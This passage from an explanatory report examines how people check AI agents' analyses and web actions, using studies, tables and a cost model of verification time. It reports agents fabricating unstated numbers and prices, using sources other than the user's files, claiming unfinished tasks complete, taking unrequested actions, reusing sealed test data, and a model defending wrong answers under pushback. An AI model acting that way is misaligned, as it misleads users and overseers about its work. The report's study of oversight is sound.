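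A checker has to recompute the total from the original data, because adding up the faulty joined table again gives the same 72,000. Analysts often rerun the agent's code, which confirms that the code runs and lets them look at intermediate results, but also repeats any mistake in it. In *NotebookRAG* (2026), 24 people with at least three years' experience in data analysis judged AI-generated notebooks (documents that combine code with its results), and most of them ran the code themselves.

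Language models can also look for errors. *Large Language Models for Spreadsheets* (2025) tested 20 models on a simple spreadsheet with 12 planted errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro found all 12, and GPT-4o mini found two. Weaker models tended to miss omissions and mechanical slips, while more advanced models were generally good at finding wrong formula references. However, a model that finds every wrong formula may still be unable to explain why a courier's delivery dates are missing.

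### What analysts looked at and what they missed

In *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?*, Gu, Shang and colleagues (2023) watched 22 professionals at a large software company check the work of Code Interpreter, an OpenAI tool that wrote and ran code on uploaded data. The researchers gave the tool requests written by data scientists and chose ten of its analyses, two correct and eight with errors it had made itself. Participants could read its explanation and code and open the original, intermediate and final tables, but they couldn't ask it questions.

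In 41 of the 52 checks, people began by working out what the tool had done, usually from its explanation and code. Once they suspected a problem, they often turned to the data. Some used quick checks. One person compared the number of rows in a merged table with a mental estimate, and another became suspicious because 2,800 flights in a day seemed too many.

Quick checks can also give false reassurance. One analyst said they would be confident in a table of shows by language and genre if the percentages added up to 100. The percentages added up to 100 for each genre, when they should have done so for each language, so someone who added them up by genre would have missed the error.

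Another participant accepted a wrong answer after a fairly careful check. The question was how many products bought in November had been returned, and the tool had counted units instead of distinct products. The participant looked through the original data and used the tool's explanation and code to recompute the answer. The result matched the tool's because the participant had adopted its mistaken definition. Recomputing an answer is a much stronger check if the checker defines the terms before reading the agent's explanation.

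Gu and colleagues don't report how many errors the analysts missed, but they list the steps in each check. By a count of those lists, analysts noticed no problem in 11 of the 39 checks of faulty analyses and raised a possible problem in 6 of the 13 checks of correct ones. 11 of 39 isn't a true miss rate, because the lists don't show whether each final verdict was right, and an analyst who noticed one problem could have missed another. The analysts had also just done a practice task with an error in it, so they were probably more suspicious than they would be at work.

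The study doesn't time individual checks either. The sessions allowed about 40 minutes for the tasks, or at most about 17 minutes per check, including time to understand the question, think aloud and fill in a short survey. Nobody did the analyses without AI, so there is no checking ratio.

Participants often noticed errors faster when the output included the tool's assumptions. In one task, it included the incorrect assumption that a column labelled "2021" held each hotel's rank that year. A reader could question that assumption without understanding the code, which matters for people who don't program much. More than half of the participants described themselves as at most somewhat comfortable with programming. Newer models may make fewer calculation errors than Code Interpreter did in 2023, but a short request can still have more than one reasonable meaning.

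### Consultants who finished sooner and were wrong more often

Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, tested consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) with and without GPT-4 on several kinds of work, and recorded both time and wrong answers. One task was a business problem that combined figures with qualitative information and had a right answer. According to BCG, the experiment had 758 participants, and the researchers expected GPT-4 to mislead anyone who relied on it completely for this task.

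The first two columns of results below come from the experiment, as Lijo reports them. The last column is his break-even cost, the time saved divided by the increase in the share of wrong answers.

| | Correct | Average time | Break-even cost of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% | 37.7 min | – |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 30.9 min | 49 min |
| GPT-4 and an overview of prompting | 60.0% | 26.2 min | 47 min |

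Consultants who got the overview saved 11.5 minutes each, but their share of wrong answers rose by 24.5 percentage points. If a wrong answer later takes c minutes to correct, the extra errors add an average of 0.245c minutes per task. GPT-4 therefore saves time overall only if c is less than 11.5 / 0.245, or about 47 minutes. Doing the task without AI takes not much less time than that, and a client who has acted on bad advice could easily lose more.

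These consultants could have spent the 11.5 minutes checking and still finished as soon as those without AI. To be as accurate as that group, they would have had to find and correct 24.5 of the 40 wrong answers they gave per hundred, or about 61%, without spoiling any correct ones. The experiment doesn't show whether 11.5 minutes would have been enough.

It also doesn't show why they checked too little. Lijo, who later ran his own test with AI reviewers, points out that they may have trusted GPT-4 too much, or they may have judged its reliability correctly but seen little reason to check carefully in a low-stakes experiment.

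Some consultants may check an answer by questioning the model, which can make things worse. Walsh, in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, describes a study of 72 BCG consultants who tried to validate GPT-4's answers while solving a problem. The more they pushed back, the more intensely GPT-4 defended its answers. The article recommends checking outside the chat. In the courier example, asking the agent whether it is sure about South might only produce a longer argument, while a list of undelivered orders would answer the question.

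The consultants' results first appeared in a working paper in September 2023, although the journal article came out in March 2026, according to the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard's *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us About When to Trust* (2026). A current model might solve this problem correctly, so the 60% is weak evidence of how often people using AI would be wrong today. People may still behave the same way when a model gives them a plausible wrong answer.

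### Faster database queries

*Natural Language Interfaces for Databases* (2025) is a more recent comparison that used a different task. Its participants already knew SQL, the standard language for querying databases. One group wrote their own queries in Snowflake, a commercial data platform. The other group described what they wanted in ordinary language, and a language model wrote the queries.

People using the model took 31% less time per query, or about 212 seconds less, but they answered 46% of the questions correctly, compared with 64% in the other group. The difference in accuracy could be due to chance, because its 95% interval runs from 39 percentage points worse to 2 points better. One session produced 11 of the 65 wrong answers in the group with the model. If the averages are accurate, using the model saves time overall only when each additional wrong answer loses less than about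 20 minutes (3.5 minutes saved per query / 0.18 additional wrong answers per query).

Errors in the unaided work also matter, since over a third of the answers people reached by writing their own queries were wrong.

People using the model put less effort into exploring how the database was organised, especially on easier questions, and concentrated on checking the query the model wrote. That may be part of the reason they were no more accurate. Exploring a database takes time, but it gives people facts to check the query against, such as that one order can have several parcels or that a column doesn't mean what its name suggests.

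### Delegating one step or the whole task

The amount of checking people have to do may also depend on how much of the work they hand over. For *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) hired 48 freelancers through Upwork and recorded their screens as they worked. Three people did each of the 16 tasks, which covered data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. The researchers chose these skills because they matter in 287 US occupations that involve computer work, though the freelancers came from fewer occupations. Four of the tasks were data analysis, such as comparing a budget with actual spending.

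The freelancers could use any tools they liked. Compared with those who used no AI, those who used it for single steps worked 24.3% faster, while those who relied on it for whole tasks were 17.7% slower and spent much of their time reviewing and debugging its output.

Wang and colleagues give two possible explanations for the slowdown. One is that verifying, debugging and correcting the AI's work took extra time, often more than doing the task by hand. The other is that people who delegated whole tasks tended to have less expertise. The two could be connected, since less experienced people may need longer to find and fix mistakes. The freelancers chose how to use AI, so the study can't separate the effect of delegating from differences between those who delegated and those who didn't.

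The sample is also very small. Only 24.5% of the freelancers' recorded workflows involved AI, and three-quarters of those used it for single steps. The 24.3% speedup is therefore based on about nine workflows, and the 17.7% slowdown on about three.

The recordings suggest a reason checking a finished analysis takes so long. People who build a spreadsheet by hand see each result as they go, so they check much of it without setting aside time for it. Freelancers who produced results with a program stopped to check them more often. When an agent does the whole analysis, nobody has watched the intermediate steps, so the person has to check them at the end.

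One small test shows how dividing the work between a person and an agent might help. An agent had failed at a data analysis task because it couldn't find the right files. When a person collected the files first, the agent produced a correct spreadsheet and finished the analysis 68.7% faster than a person working alone. The researchers already had a program to check the result, but a user without one would have to spend some of the saved time checking it.

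The agents took 88.3% less time than the freelancers on tasks that both completed successfully. That figure, like GDPval's naive ratio, excludes time spent checking the work. The agents' success rates were also 32.5% to 49.5% lower than the freelancers'.

Some of the failures would have been hard to spot from the output alone. One agent couldn't read the amounts in images of bills, so it entered plausible made-up numbers in a spreadsheet without saying so. The formulas in such a spreadsheet can be correct and the totals consistent, but comparing a few entries with the bills would reveal the made-up numbers in minutes. Another agent had trouble reading the company reports the user supplied and looked for reports online instead. Its figures could match the reports it found but not the ones the user supplied, so a checker needs to confirm which files the agent used before comparing any numbers.

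## Web and computer-use agents: checking what was done

A *computer-use agent* uses the same screens as a person, clicking, typing and moving between websites or desktop programs. Like an agent that analyses data, it may return an answer that someone has to check. It can also change things, for example by filling a shopping cart, booking a room or sending a message, and its account of those changes may be wrong.

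### The answer, the state left behind and the side effects

Suppose someone asks an agent to book the cheapest hotel near a conference for the nights of 3 and 4 May, with free cancellation. The agent replies that it has booked a room for 210. The user has to check the answer (whether a cheaper hotel met the conditions) and the state the agent left behind (whether the booking exists, for the right nights and on the right terms). The agent may also have done things nobody asked for, such as joining a loyalty scheme to get the price or emailing the confirmation to everyone on the calendar entry.

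The user can look at the *final state*, here the booking page and the mailbox, or read the trace of what the agent did.

| Question | Final state | Trace |
|---|---|---|
| Is the booking for the right nights? | Shows the nights booked | Shows what the agent tried to enter |
| Did the agent miss a cheaper hotel? | Gives no sign of it | Shows the search and filters, but not hotels the agent never saw |
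| Did the agent email anyone? | Shows it only in the mailbox | Shows the step, if the reader notices it |

The final state is usually quicker to check than the full trace, because most of a trace has no bearing on the result. *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) examined 96 runs by web agents, which averaged 12.3 steps and 5.2 page visits. Checking the answer required an average of only 3.1 of those steps and 2.2 of those pages. The rest included loading homepages, scrolling and failed attempts. Labelling the steps took the researchers about 20 hours, or 12 to 13 minutes per run.

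Links to the pages the agent visited are shorter, but they often open without the filters the agent had set. If an agent names the cheapest student apartment in Detroit, a user who follows the link may have to enter the city, the student filter and the sort order again, which is most of the original task. HANSEL, a system built by Zhang and colleagues, reopens the relevant pages with those settings in place. In a study with 14 participants, it significantly reduced the time people took on the tasks they completed correctly. HANSEL found 86% of the relevant pages across the 96 runs, so people who rely on it will sometimes not see a page they need.

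### Approving a step before it happens

Checking the final state is too late if the agent has already paid for a non-refundable room. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends that people preview or approve high-impact actions beforehand. It also recommends an explicit rule for payments, deletions, passwords, permission changes and messages to outsiders. Low-risk browsing can go ahead with a log and a check afterwards.

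Approving a payment takes one click, but deciding whether to approve it takes the same check of the hotel, nights and terms as before. If the approval screen shows only the price, the user still has to open the booking. A mistake caught before payment does less harm, because the user has nothing to cancel or apologise for.

People who approve an agent's actions one at a time can also miss their combined effect. A company might allow an agent to export a customer list and to email files, but never to email that list. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) addresses this with an approval screen that links each request to the agent's earlier actions and their combined effect. Its experiment compares this screen with three simpler ones, using 80 volunteers who each made 12 decisions.

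Asking for approval at every step would catch mistakes early, but *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) warns that constant requests lead to fatigue and superficial consent. They also take time. One participant interviewed for *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) said they would rather do the task themselves than check every step.

For steps that the agent can redo, a few checks along the way may be enough. Suppose an agent enters the wrong date at step 5 of a 30-step task. If the user checks only at the end, the agent has to redo 26 steps, but if the user also checks after step 10, it has to redo only 6. Zhou and colleagues built a model that chooses when to check by weighing the time each check takes against the work it could save. In their experiment, 48 people who supervised agents and repaired their mistakes finished 13.5% faster with intermediate checks than with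 a single check at the end, and 81% preferred them.

### A pizza, some recipes and a family trip to the aquarium

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people check such agents, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft Research system that shows the agent's plan, actions, summaries and screenshots. Users can edit the plan, take over the browser and approve irreversible actions.

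In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could step in whenever they liked. The table leaves out attempts that ran out of time or hit technical problems. Some participants changed their request after seeing a result, and the researchers counted those attempts separately.

| Task | Completed attempts | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Add a Hawaiian pizza from a named restaurant to the cart | 9 | 1 |
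| List every tuna appetizer on a recipe site in a file | 10 | 5 |
| Work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes | 12 | 10 |

These are errors in the joint work of the person and the agent, so the person had missed them or failed to fix them. In the one wrong pizza order, the participant had added garlic puffs and fries. According to the log, the agent had put three items in the cart, and the participant believed this, but the cart contained only two. The participant could have found the mistake in seconds by looking at the cart.

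Most of the wrong recipe lists left recipes out because the agent never scrolled down to the site's appetizer section, although the section's heading was visible. One of the ten lists was fully correct. The researchers accepted four others that were reasonable but incomplete or different from the expected answer. One participant noticed that the agent had found five of six recipes and decided that was good enough.

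The aquarium task involved a family of two adults, a five-year-old and a two-year-old that would visit four times in a year. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the child's ticket price and made one up. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of them worked out the right answer. Ticket prices also changed from day to day, and the three participants who noticed this differed on whether to use the average price, the highest price or weekend prices only. Only two participants noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price.

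The researchers counted the agent's default choices as correct unless a participant had asked for something else, so the failure rates would be higher under a stricter standard. Some participants had doubts that they didn't follow up. One saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website, said this defeated the point and decided to trust it anyway.

### Three ways to summarise a trace

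The participants found Magentic-UI's trace long and repetitive, so the second study tested three shorter summaries. Flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order, Citation explained the answer in a paragraph with links to screenshots, and Specification listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made. The researchers wrote the summaries by hand. With each design, each participant judged three finished answers, two of which were wrong, and could still open the full trace.

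Before each check, participants estimated how long the task would take them by hand. The last column of the table gives a rough checking ratio based on those estimates.

| | Flowchart | Citation | Specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts on wrong answers | 39% | 52% | 65% |
| Correct verdicts on right answers | 92% | 83% | 100% |
| Average checking time | 6.5 min | 6.5 min | 8.7 min |
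| Estimated time to do the task by hand | 7.5 min | 7.7 min | 7.1 min |
| Checking ratio | 0.87 | 0.85 | 1.23 |

Checking took nearly as long as participants thought the task would take, or longer, and they still misjudged many of the wrong answers. These ratios of checking time to estimated task time are probably too high. The measured checking time included thinking aloud and writing explanations, and the longest estimate participants could choose was "10+" minutes, which may have lowered the average estimate. The task times were also guesses, and the developers in METR's study showed how unreliable people's guesses about their own working time can be.

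Specification had the best accuracy, but each design had its own tasks, so Specification's may just have been easier to judge. Participants' explanations are more informative. Six participants accepted wrong answers because the agent's process seemed reasonable. An agent can follow a sensible plan and still misread a page, and a flowchart of the plan doesn't show that error.

### Faster checks that missed just as much

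For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the list of requirements and assumptions with the full trace. Clicking a requirement took the user to the relevant screenshot or text, with highlights. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers from an agent running on GPT-5, four with this interface and four with a version of the standard trace. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants had about five minutes for each answer.

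| | Standard trace | New interface | Hedges' g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 3.9 min | 3.7 min | −0.29 |
| Average time when they caught a wrong answer | 4.5 min | 3.8 min | −0.65 |
| Correct verdicts | 73% | 77% | 0.18 |
| Confidence when they missed a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 |

*Hedges' g* is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual results vary, then reduced slightly because small samples exaggerate it. Participants who caught an error did so 41.2 seconds faster with the new interface, and their times had a standard deviation of about 61.7 seconds. The ratio is about 0.67, which the correction reduces to 0.65. The minus sign in the table means less time. The researchers treat 0.2 as a small effect, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large.

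The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers they judged with each interface. Accuracy rose from 73% to 77% only because of two right answers that people using the standard trace had rejected by mistake.

Participants who missed an error were nearly "quite confident" with the new interface, compared with between "somewhat" and "moderately" confident without it. The green ticks beside the requirements may have contributed, because they were based on the agent's own account and appeared even when the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement. Someone who is more confident in a wrong answer is presumably less likely to check it again before acting on it.

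All of these effects are uncertain because the study had 12 participants. The 95% interval for the −0.65 estimate extends to 0.12, which would mean slightly slower checks, and the interval for the 0.85 estimate starts at about zero.

Participants also had a browser, and many redid the task themselves. This may have reduced the difference between the interfaces, since someone who redoes the task hardly needs the trace. It also means that a check could take about as long as doing the work. Several participants said they wouldn't take that much trouble in everyday life, especially when little was at stake, so ordinary users might miss more than 11 errors out of 24. Haste doesn't seem to explain the misses in the study, since people who missed an error with the standard trace spent an average of 4.2 minutes, almost as long as those who caught one.

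### How long it takes to find things in a trace

In *AgentGUI*, Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) timed eight people as they looked up facts in agents' traces. The agents had been training an image classifier or improving a prompt for medical questions, so the times are only a rough guide to checking web tasks. Each participant answered 14 or 15 questions about one run in AgentGUI, which shows the agent's reasoning, actions and files separately. They also answered a similar number about another run in a standard dashboard.

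Participants averaged 90 seconds per question with AgentGUI and 145 seconds with the dashboard, a saving of 38%. Accuracy was 93% with AgentGUI and 80% with the dashboard, though one score of 50% with the dashboard accounts for part of that difference. The participants only had to find facts, such as which files the agent had written. Unlike those in the third Magentic-UI study, they didn't have to decide whether the agent's work was good enough to use.

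Answering 14 questions at those speeds takes 21 minutes with AgentGUI or 34 with the dashboard. The runs lasted between 19 and 40 minutes, so finding out what the agent had done took about as long as the run itself. An ordinary user would probably have fewer questions but wouldn't have the hints Zhao and colleagues gave about where to look.

Reading the trace can still be worthwhile. In one of the training runs, the agent tested its classifier twice on data that was supposed to stay sealed. Someone who checked only the final score would miss this, and it matters because an agent that sees the test results more than once can pick the better attempt.

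### Scripts that test the final state

Benchmarks for web agents often use a script to check the agent's answer, the address of the last page it visited, or a record in the site's database. Like the tests for Bun, such a script takes time to write, but running it then takes almost no effort.

Scripts can reject work that a person would accept. WebArena-Lite is a set of 165 tasks on test versions of shopping, forum, code-hosting and map websites. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, Gan, He and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.5 on all of the tasks in four configurations. The scripts accepted 192 of the 660 runs. People then reviewed the 468 rejected runs and found that 47 had completed the task, so the scripts missed about a fifth of the successes the audit counted.

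Some of the 47 gave the right answer in a format the script didn't recognise. In others, the agent made the requested change but the script's last rule missed it, or the agent reached a valid result but ended the run incorrectly. Most of these problems would matter little to a user. On one task, the agent worked out a driving time of about three hours and 24 minutes, then sent badly formatted commands to finish, and the system recorded an error.

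The reviewers looked only at rejected runs, so the audit can't show how often the scripts accepted bad work. That rate would matter more to someone who uses a script instead of checking the work. A script that looks up the hotel booking could confirm the nights and the price but miss the agent's unwanted email, because nobody wrote a rule about email.

The agent's own claims are a poor substitute for a script. In the best configuration, 102 runs still counted as failures after the review, and in seven of them the agent had reported that the task was 100% complete. In another run, it entered the dates for a sales report but stopped before running it.

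*Back to Basics* (2026) compared two ways to check agents' runs, using scripts and using a model that judges screenshots. The two disagreed on 253 of 3,689 runs, about 7%. People audited 60 disagreements from an earlier version of the tasks. They agreed with the model in 34 of the 36 runs that only the model had accepted, and with the script in 19 of the 24 that only the script had accepted. In these disagreements, both methods rejected good work more often than they accepted bad work.

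Most everyday requests have no script to check them, and writing one for a single hotel booking would take longer than looking at the booking. A model can write the script, but it may test the wrong thing. *VeriCUA* (2026) compares generated scripts with other automated checks on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks. The generated scripts accepted 26% of failed runs, and a model reading screenshots accepted 28%. The paper's method, which explores the program before deciding what to test, accepted 14%. It reached a verdict on only 78% of the runs and was right about 89% of those, and someone would have to check the rest.

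### Models that judge the trace

A model can judge an agent's work by reading the trace, without a script for each task. *AGENTHORIZON* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such judges notice small but important mistakes in long tasks. People wrote pairs of similar requests and recorded themselves carrying out each one, typically in about 120 steps. Swapping the recordings within a pair gave competent work that didn't match the request. In one case, the request was for a logo with a triangle, and the recording showed someone making one with a pentagon.

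GPT-5.5, which could search the recording and open screenshots, was the best judge on the harder recordings. It accepted 72% of the correct ones and rejected 90% of the wrong ones. Other models accepted more of the correct ones but rejected fewer of the wrong ones. The table applies the measured rates to an invented set of 100 runs, 60 of them correct.

| Judge | Correct runs accepted (of 60) | Wrong runs accepted (of 40) | Wrong runs among those accepted |
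|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, opening screenshots as needed | 43 | 4 | 8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, opening screenshots as needed | 46 | 10 | 18% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B, given all the screenshots | 56 | 15 | 21% |

Using GPT-5.5 as a filter would cut the share of wrong results from 40% to 8%, but it would also reject 17 correct runs, which someone would have to check or redo. Qwen would reject only four correct runs but let through nearly four times as many wrong ones as GPT-5.5. On the easier recordings, Qwen's accuracy averaged 96% across correct and wrong runs. All the wrong recordings were near misses, so judges may do better on ordinary failures in which the agent crashes or gets stuck.

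The judges were worst at recognising unrequested side effects. GPT-5.5 identified them as such in 24% of cases, and no other model using tools exceeded about 12%. A judge could still reject the recording for another reason, so GPT-5.5 didn't necessarily accept the other 76%. In one recording, the person completed a project-management task but also posted an unrequested message to a channel for all staff. GPT-5.5 rejected the recording, but Claude Opus 4.7 accepted it because the requested work was done.

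Lù and colleagues also tested a judge with less information. Given only the request and the final screenshot, it was right 49% of the time, no better than chance. Given the request and a log of actions but no screenshots, it was right 58% of the time. The last screen of a 120-step task may not show a file the person shared at step 40 or a message sent from another program. A hotel booking that fits on one page is much easier to judge from its final state.

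People also sometimes disagree with automated judges on real agent runs. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) measures this agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The paper's own judge scored 0.64 and 0.58 on two sets of runs, while two older judges scored between 0.13 and 0.44.

AgentHorizon's records also give a rough time for human checking. The company that supplied the recordings reported that reviewing all 850 against the swapped requests took 212.5 hours, or 15 minutes each. The recordings last 166 hours, just under 12 minutes each, which gives a checking ratio of about 1.3. But the people who made the recordings had planned the tasks themselves, so a newcomer would need more than 12 minutes. The reviewers also had to classify each mistake, which added to their time. Checking with GPT-5.5 cost about $0.40 per recording, and the model opened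 12 screenshots on average, so a first pass by a model is cheap even if a person has to recheck some of its verdicts.

### Why a cart is cheaper to check than a price comparison

To check the pizza order, the user only needs to look at the restaurant, the pizza and the number of items in the cart. The agent may have spent ten minutes finding the menu and closing pop-ups, but the user doesn't need to repeat those steps. If the user had asked for the cheapest Hawaiian pizza in town, the same cart would take much longer to check, because the user would also need the prices at other restaurants.

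A request to find all of something has the same problem. A user can check whether five recipes contain tuna in a minute or two, but has to go through the appetizer section, as the agent should have done, to find out whether there is a sixth. The extreme case is an answer that nothing exists, which leaves the user no item to open. In the second Magentic-UI study, the agent reported that no gym near a park in New York offered classes before 7 a.m., but three did. In both cases the user has to search again, as with sources missing from a written report. A count can shorten the work. If the filter was right and the site shows six results but the agent's file has five rows, something is missing.

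The aquarium comparison depends on several numbers that the final answer doesn't show. Let *a* be the price of an adult day ticket, *c* the price for the five-year-old and *m* the cost of the annual passes. If the two-year-old gets in free, the saving over four visits is

4(2*a* + *c*) − *m*.

If the agent guesses the child's ticket $5 too low, the reported saving is $20 too low, and the wrong figure looks as plausible as the right one. Checking the multiplication wouldn't reveal the error. In the third study, participants often checked the arithmetic, where it was clear whether the agent was right, and missed errors elsewhere. To check the saving, the user has to look up all three prices, which is the whole original task except for a line of arithmetic.

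Unstated preferences make checking harder because the user may not know that the agent made a choice. Participants wanted the aquarium's changing prices handled in three different ways, and the family could live inside or outside Washington State, so up to six answers were defensible. The agent's choice also seemed to depend on how the website was built. On the aquarium's site, where residents had to tick a box, it assumed that the family lived outside the state, but on a children's museum's site that listed all its prices on one page, it assumed that they lived in Washington.

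If an agent states its assumption about where the user lives, the user can check it in a second. Participants liked being asked about such assumptions, preferably all at once, though asking about every small choice would bring back the constant interruptions. Correcting an assumption can take much longer than spotting it. Both participants who noticed the residency assumption asked for resident prices, but the agent failed to provide them.

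## How much checking is worth the time

Several participants in the web-agent studies said they wouldn't check so carefully in everyday life, when little was at stake. That can be sensible, because a check is worth the time only if it's likely enough to catch a fault that would later cause more trouble than the check. Lijo turns this trade-off into a formula for how long a careful person should spend checking.

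### When another minute stops paying

Suppose a draft is faulty with probability q. If there is a fault, someone who checks for V minutes finds it with probability

1 − exp(−V/κ),

where κ (kappa) is the average time it takes to find a fault that is there. With κ = 5 minutes, a five-minute check catches 63% of faults, a ten-minute check 86% and a fifteen-minute check 95%. The curve comes from search theory, which B. O. Koopman set out in a 1946 report for the US Navy. It describes someone who looks steadily with no better idea of where the target is.

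Fixing a fault takes R minutes if the checker finds it. If it escapes, dealing with it later costs c minutes, often of someone else's time. The expected cost of checking, repair and escaped faults is therefore

V + qR(1 − exp(−V/κ)) + qc·exp(−V/κ).

After V minutes, one more minute finds a fault with probability of about (q/κ)·exp(−V/κ), and each find saves c − R minutes. The person should carry on until another minute of checking saves only a minute:

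(q(c − R)/κ)·exp(−V/κ) = 1.

At the start of the check, the exponential term is 1, so even the first minute pays only if q is above

q† = κ/(c − R).

If the error rate q is above the break-even rate q†, the best checking time V is κ ln(q/q†). Otherwise, it is zero.

Lijo's example has κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600, so each escaped fault means ten hours of lost time. The break-even rate is 5/590, or about 0.85%. The table applies the formulas to several error rates. Its last two columns leave out the time spent specifying the task and waiting.

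| Faulty drafts (q) | Best checking time | Share of faults caught | Drafts delivered with a fault | Expected cost, best check | Expected cost, no check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 min | 97% | 0.85% | 25.8 min | 180 min |
| 10% | 12.3 min | 92% | 0.85% | 18.3 min | 60 min |
| 3% | 6.3 min | 72% | 0.85% | 11.6 min | 18 min |
| 1% | 0.8 min | 15% | 0.85% | 5.9 min | 6 min |
| 0.5% | 0 min | 0% | 0.50% | 3 min | 3 min |

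The best checking time depends heavily on c, the time lost when a fault escapes, which is hard to estimate. At q = 10%, the best check takes about 24 minutes if an escaped fault wastes 6,000 minutes, but if it wastes only 60, it is best not to check at all. The best choice for the person checking can also differ from the best choice for everyone involved. If an escaped fault wastes 600 minutes in total but only 60 of the checker's own, the checker is better off skipping the check, and other people lose the remaining 540 minutes each time a fault escapes.

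### Why a better agent may not mean fewer errors

As the agent improves from 30% faulty drafts to 1%, the best checking time falls from 17.8 minutes to less than one, but the share of delivered drafts that contain a fault stays the same (fourth column of the table). The person stops checking when the chance of an undiscovered fault has fallen to q†, and with a better agent that chance starts lower, so they stop sooner. Koopman found the same pattern in 1957 for a search spread over several areas. The best plan puts more effort into the areas where the target is more likely to be, and leaves every searched area with the same chance that the target is still there.

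When the agent's error rate q is above q†, lowering it shortens checking but doesn't reduce the faults in the delivered work. Each tenfold fall in q within this range saves 11.5 minutes of checking (κ ln 10). Below q†, nobody checks the work and every fault is delivered, so a lower q means fewer faults.

If faults become easier to find, so that κ falls from 5 minutes to 2.5, q† halves to 0.42%, and the share of drafts delivered with a fault also halves. At q = 10%, the best check shortens from 12.3 minutes to 7.9. At q = 1%, it lengthens from 0.8 minutes to 2.1, because a check that was worth little before is now worth more.

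### The cost of trusting an agent too much

These results assume that the person knows the agent's error rate. Suppose the rate is 10% but the person believes it's 1%. They check each draft for 0.8 minutes instead of 12.3, and the share of drafts delivered with a fault rises from 0.85% to 8.5%. They appear to save about 12 minutes per draft, including time on repairs they no longer make. But the extra faults they miss add an average of 46 minutes per draft later, so the net loss is about 34 minutes per draft.

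In general, someone who underestimates the error rate by a factor of m, but still checks a little, loses

κ(m − 1 − ln m)

minutes per draft. The same formula covers overestimates, with m below 1, and these are much cheaper. Someone who believes the rate is 30% when it's 3% checks for 11.5 minutes too long, but catches enough extra faults to cut the net loss to 7 minutes.

### A test on AI reviewers

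Lijo tested part of the model by having an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, check one-page briefs with nine figures from the filings of three companies. Lijo planted one wrong figure in some drafts, such as a figure from the wrong period or another company, and left the others without errors. The reviewer could look up one line of a filing at a time, and nine lookups were enough to check the whole brief. The prompt counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours, so a full check took 27 minutes and saved time on average if more than 4.5% of drafts had an error (27/600).

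In the main comparison, the reviewer received the same 40 draft briefs with different descriptions of the agent that wrote them. Twelve of the drafts (30%) were faulty. When Lijo told the reviewer the true rate, no wrong figure got through. When he told it the rate was 3%, it made no lookups on 29 of the drafts, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of the briefs. Using the times set in the prompt, this saved about 21 minutes of checking per brief but added 135 minutes of later work.

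The reviewer's reasoning was sound given the 3% error rate it had been told. At that rate, skipping the check loses an expected 18 minutes, while a full check takes 27. The reviewer also corrected the wrong figure every time it looked up a line that exposed one, so it missed errors only when it didn't look up those lines. Adding an instruction to treat claims about the agent's record as unverified barely helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the reviewer described the 3% figure as unverified and then checked nothing, and wrong figures still got through in 17.5% of the briefs.

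Other results fit the model less well. When Lijo gave the reviewer the true error rate, which ranged from 2% to 30%, it checked more on average as the rate rose, as the formula predicts. But in 96% of reviews it checked either nothing or everything. Partial checks would have been useful, since a single lookup caught about a third of the planted errors.

The test isn't direct evidence about people, who don't usually get a prompt listing the cost of each minute and each mistake. It used one reviewer model on one kind of task and was large enough to detect only big effects. It also couldn't show whether the share of errors that reviewers miss stays the same as agents improve, because a full check of nine figures caught every error.

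### Where the formulas stop working

The exponential curve describes a search that never quite finishes, but a person can finish checking a brief with nine figures. The curve also assumes that the remaining faults stay equally easy to find as the check goes on. Lijo tried curves on which faults become easier or harder to find over time. With these curves, the best checking time no longer followed the logarithm of the error rate, and the share of faults that escaped changed with the quality of the agent. Trusting the agent too much still never made the work slower or left fewer faults in it in any of his 12 comparisons. He also proves that this holds for any detection curve, as long as the person otherwise chooses the best checking time.

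The formula also assumes that the person sets the checking time in advance and keeps reading after finding a fault. If they stop at the first fault, 0.60% of drafts go out faulty when q is 30%, and 0.84% when q is 2%. Slightly more faulty drafts then go out with a better agent, because a person who has looked for a while without finding anything becomes more confident that the draft is sound.

The model assumes that each draft has at most one important fault, that repairs always work, and that checkers never raise false alarms. Real drafts can have several faults, and a repair can introduce another. The formulas are therefore better for deciding whether checking time should increase or decrease than for calculating exactly how long it should be.

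### How people respond to effort and stakes

People seem to weigh the effort of checking against what they could gain. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five online studies with 731 people. In most of them, participants chose which of four exits led out of a maze, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. The researchers measured how often people accepted a wrong suggestion.

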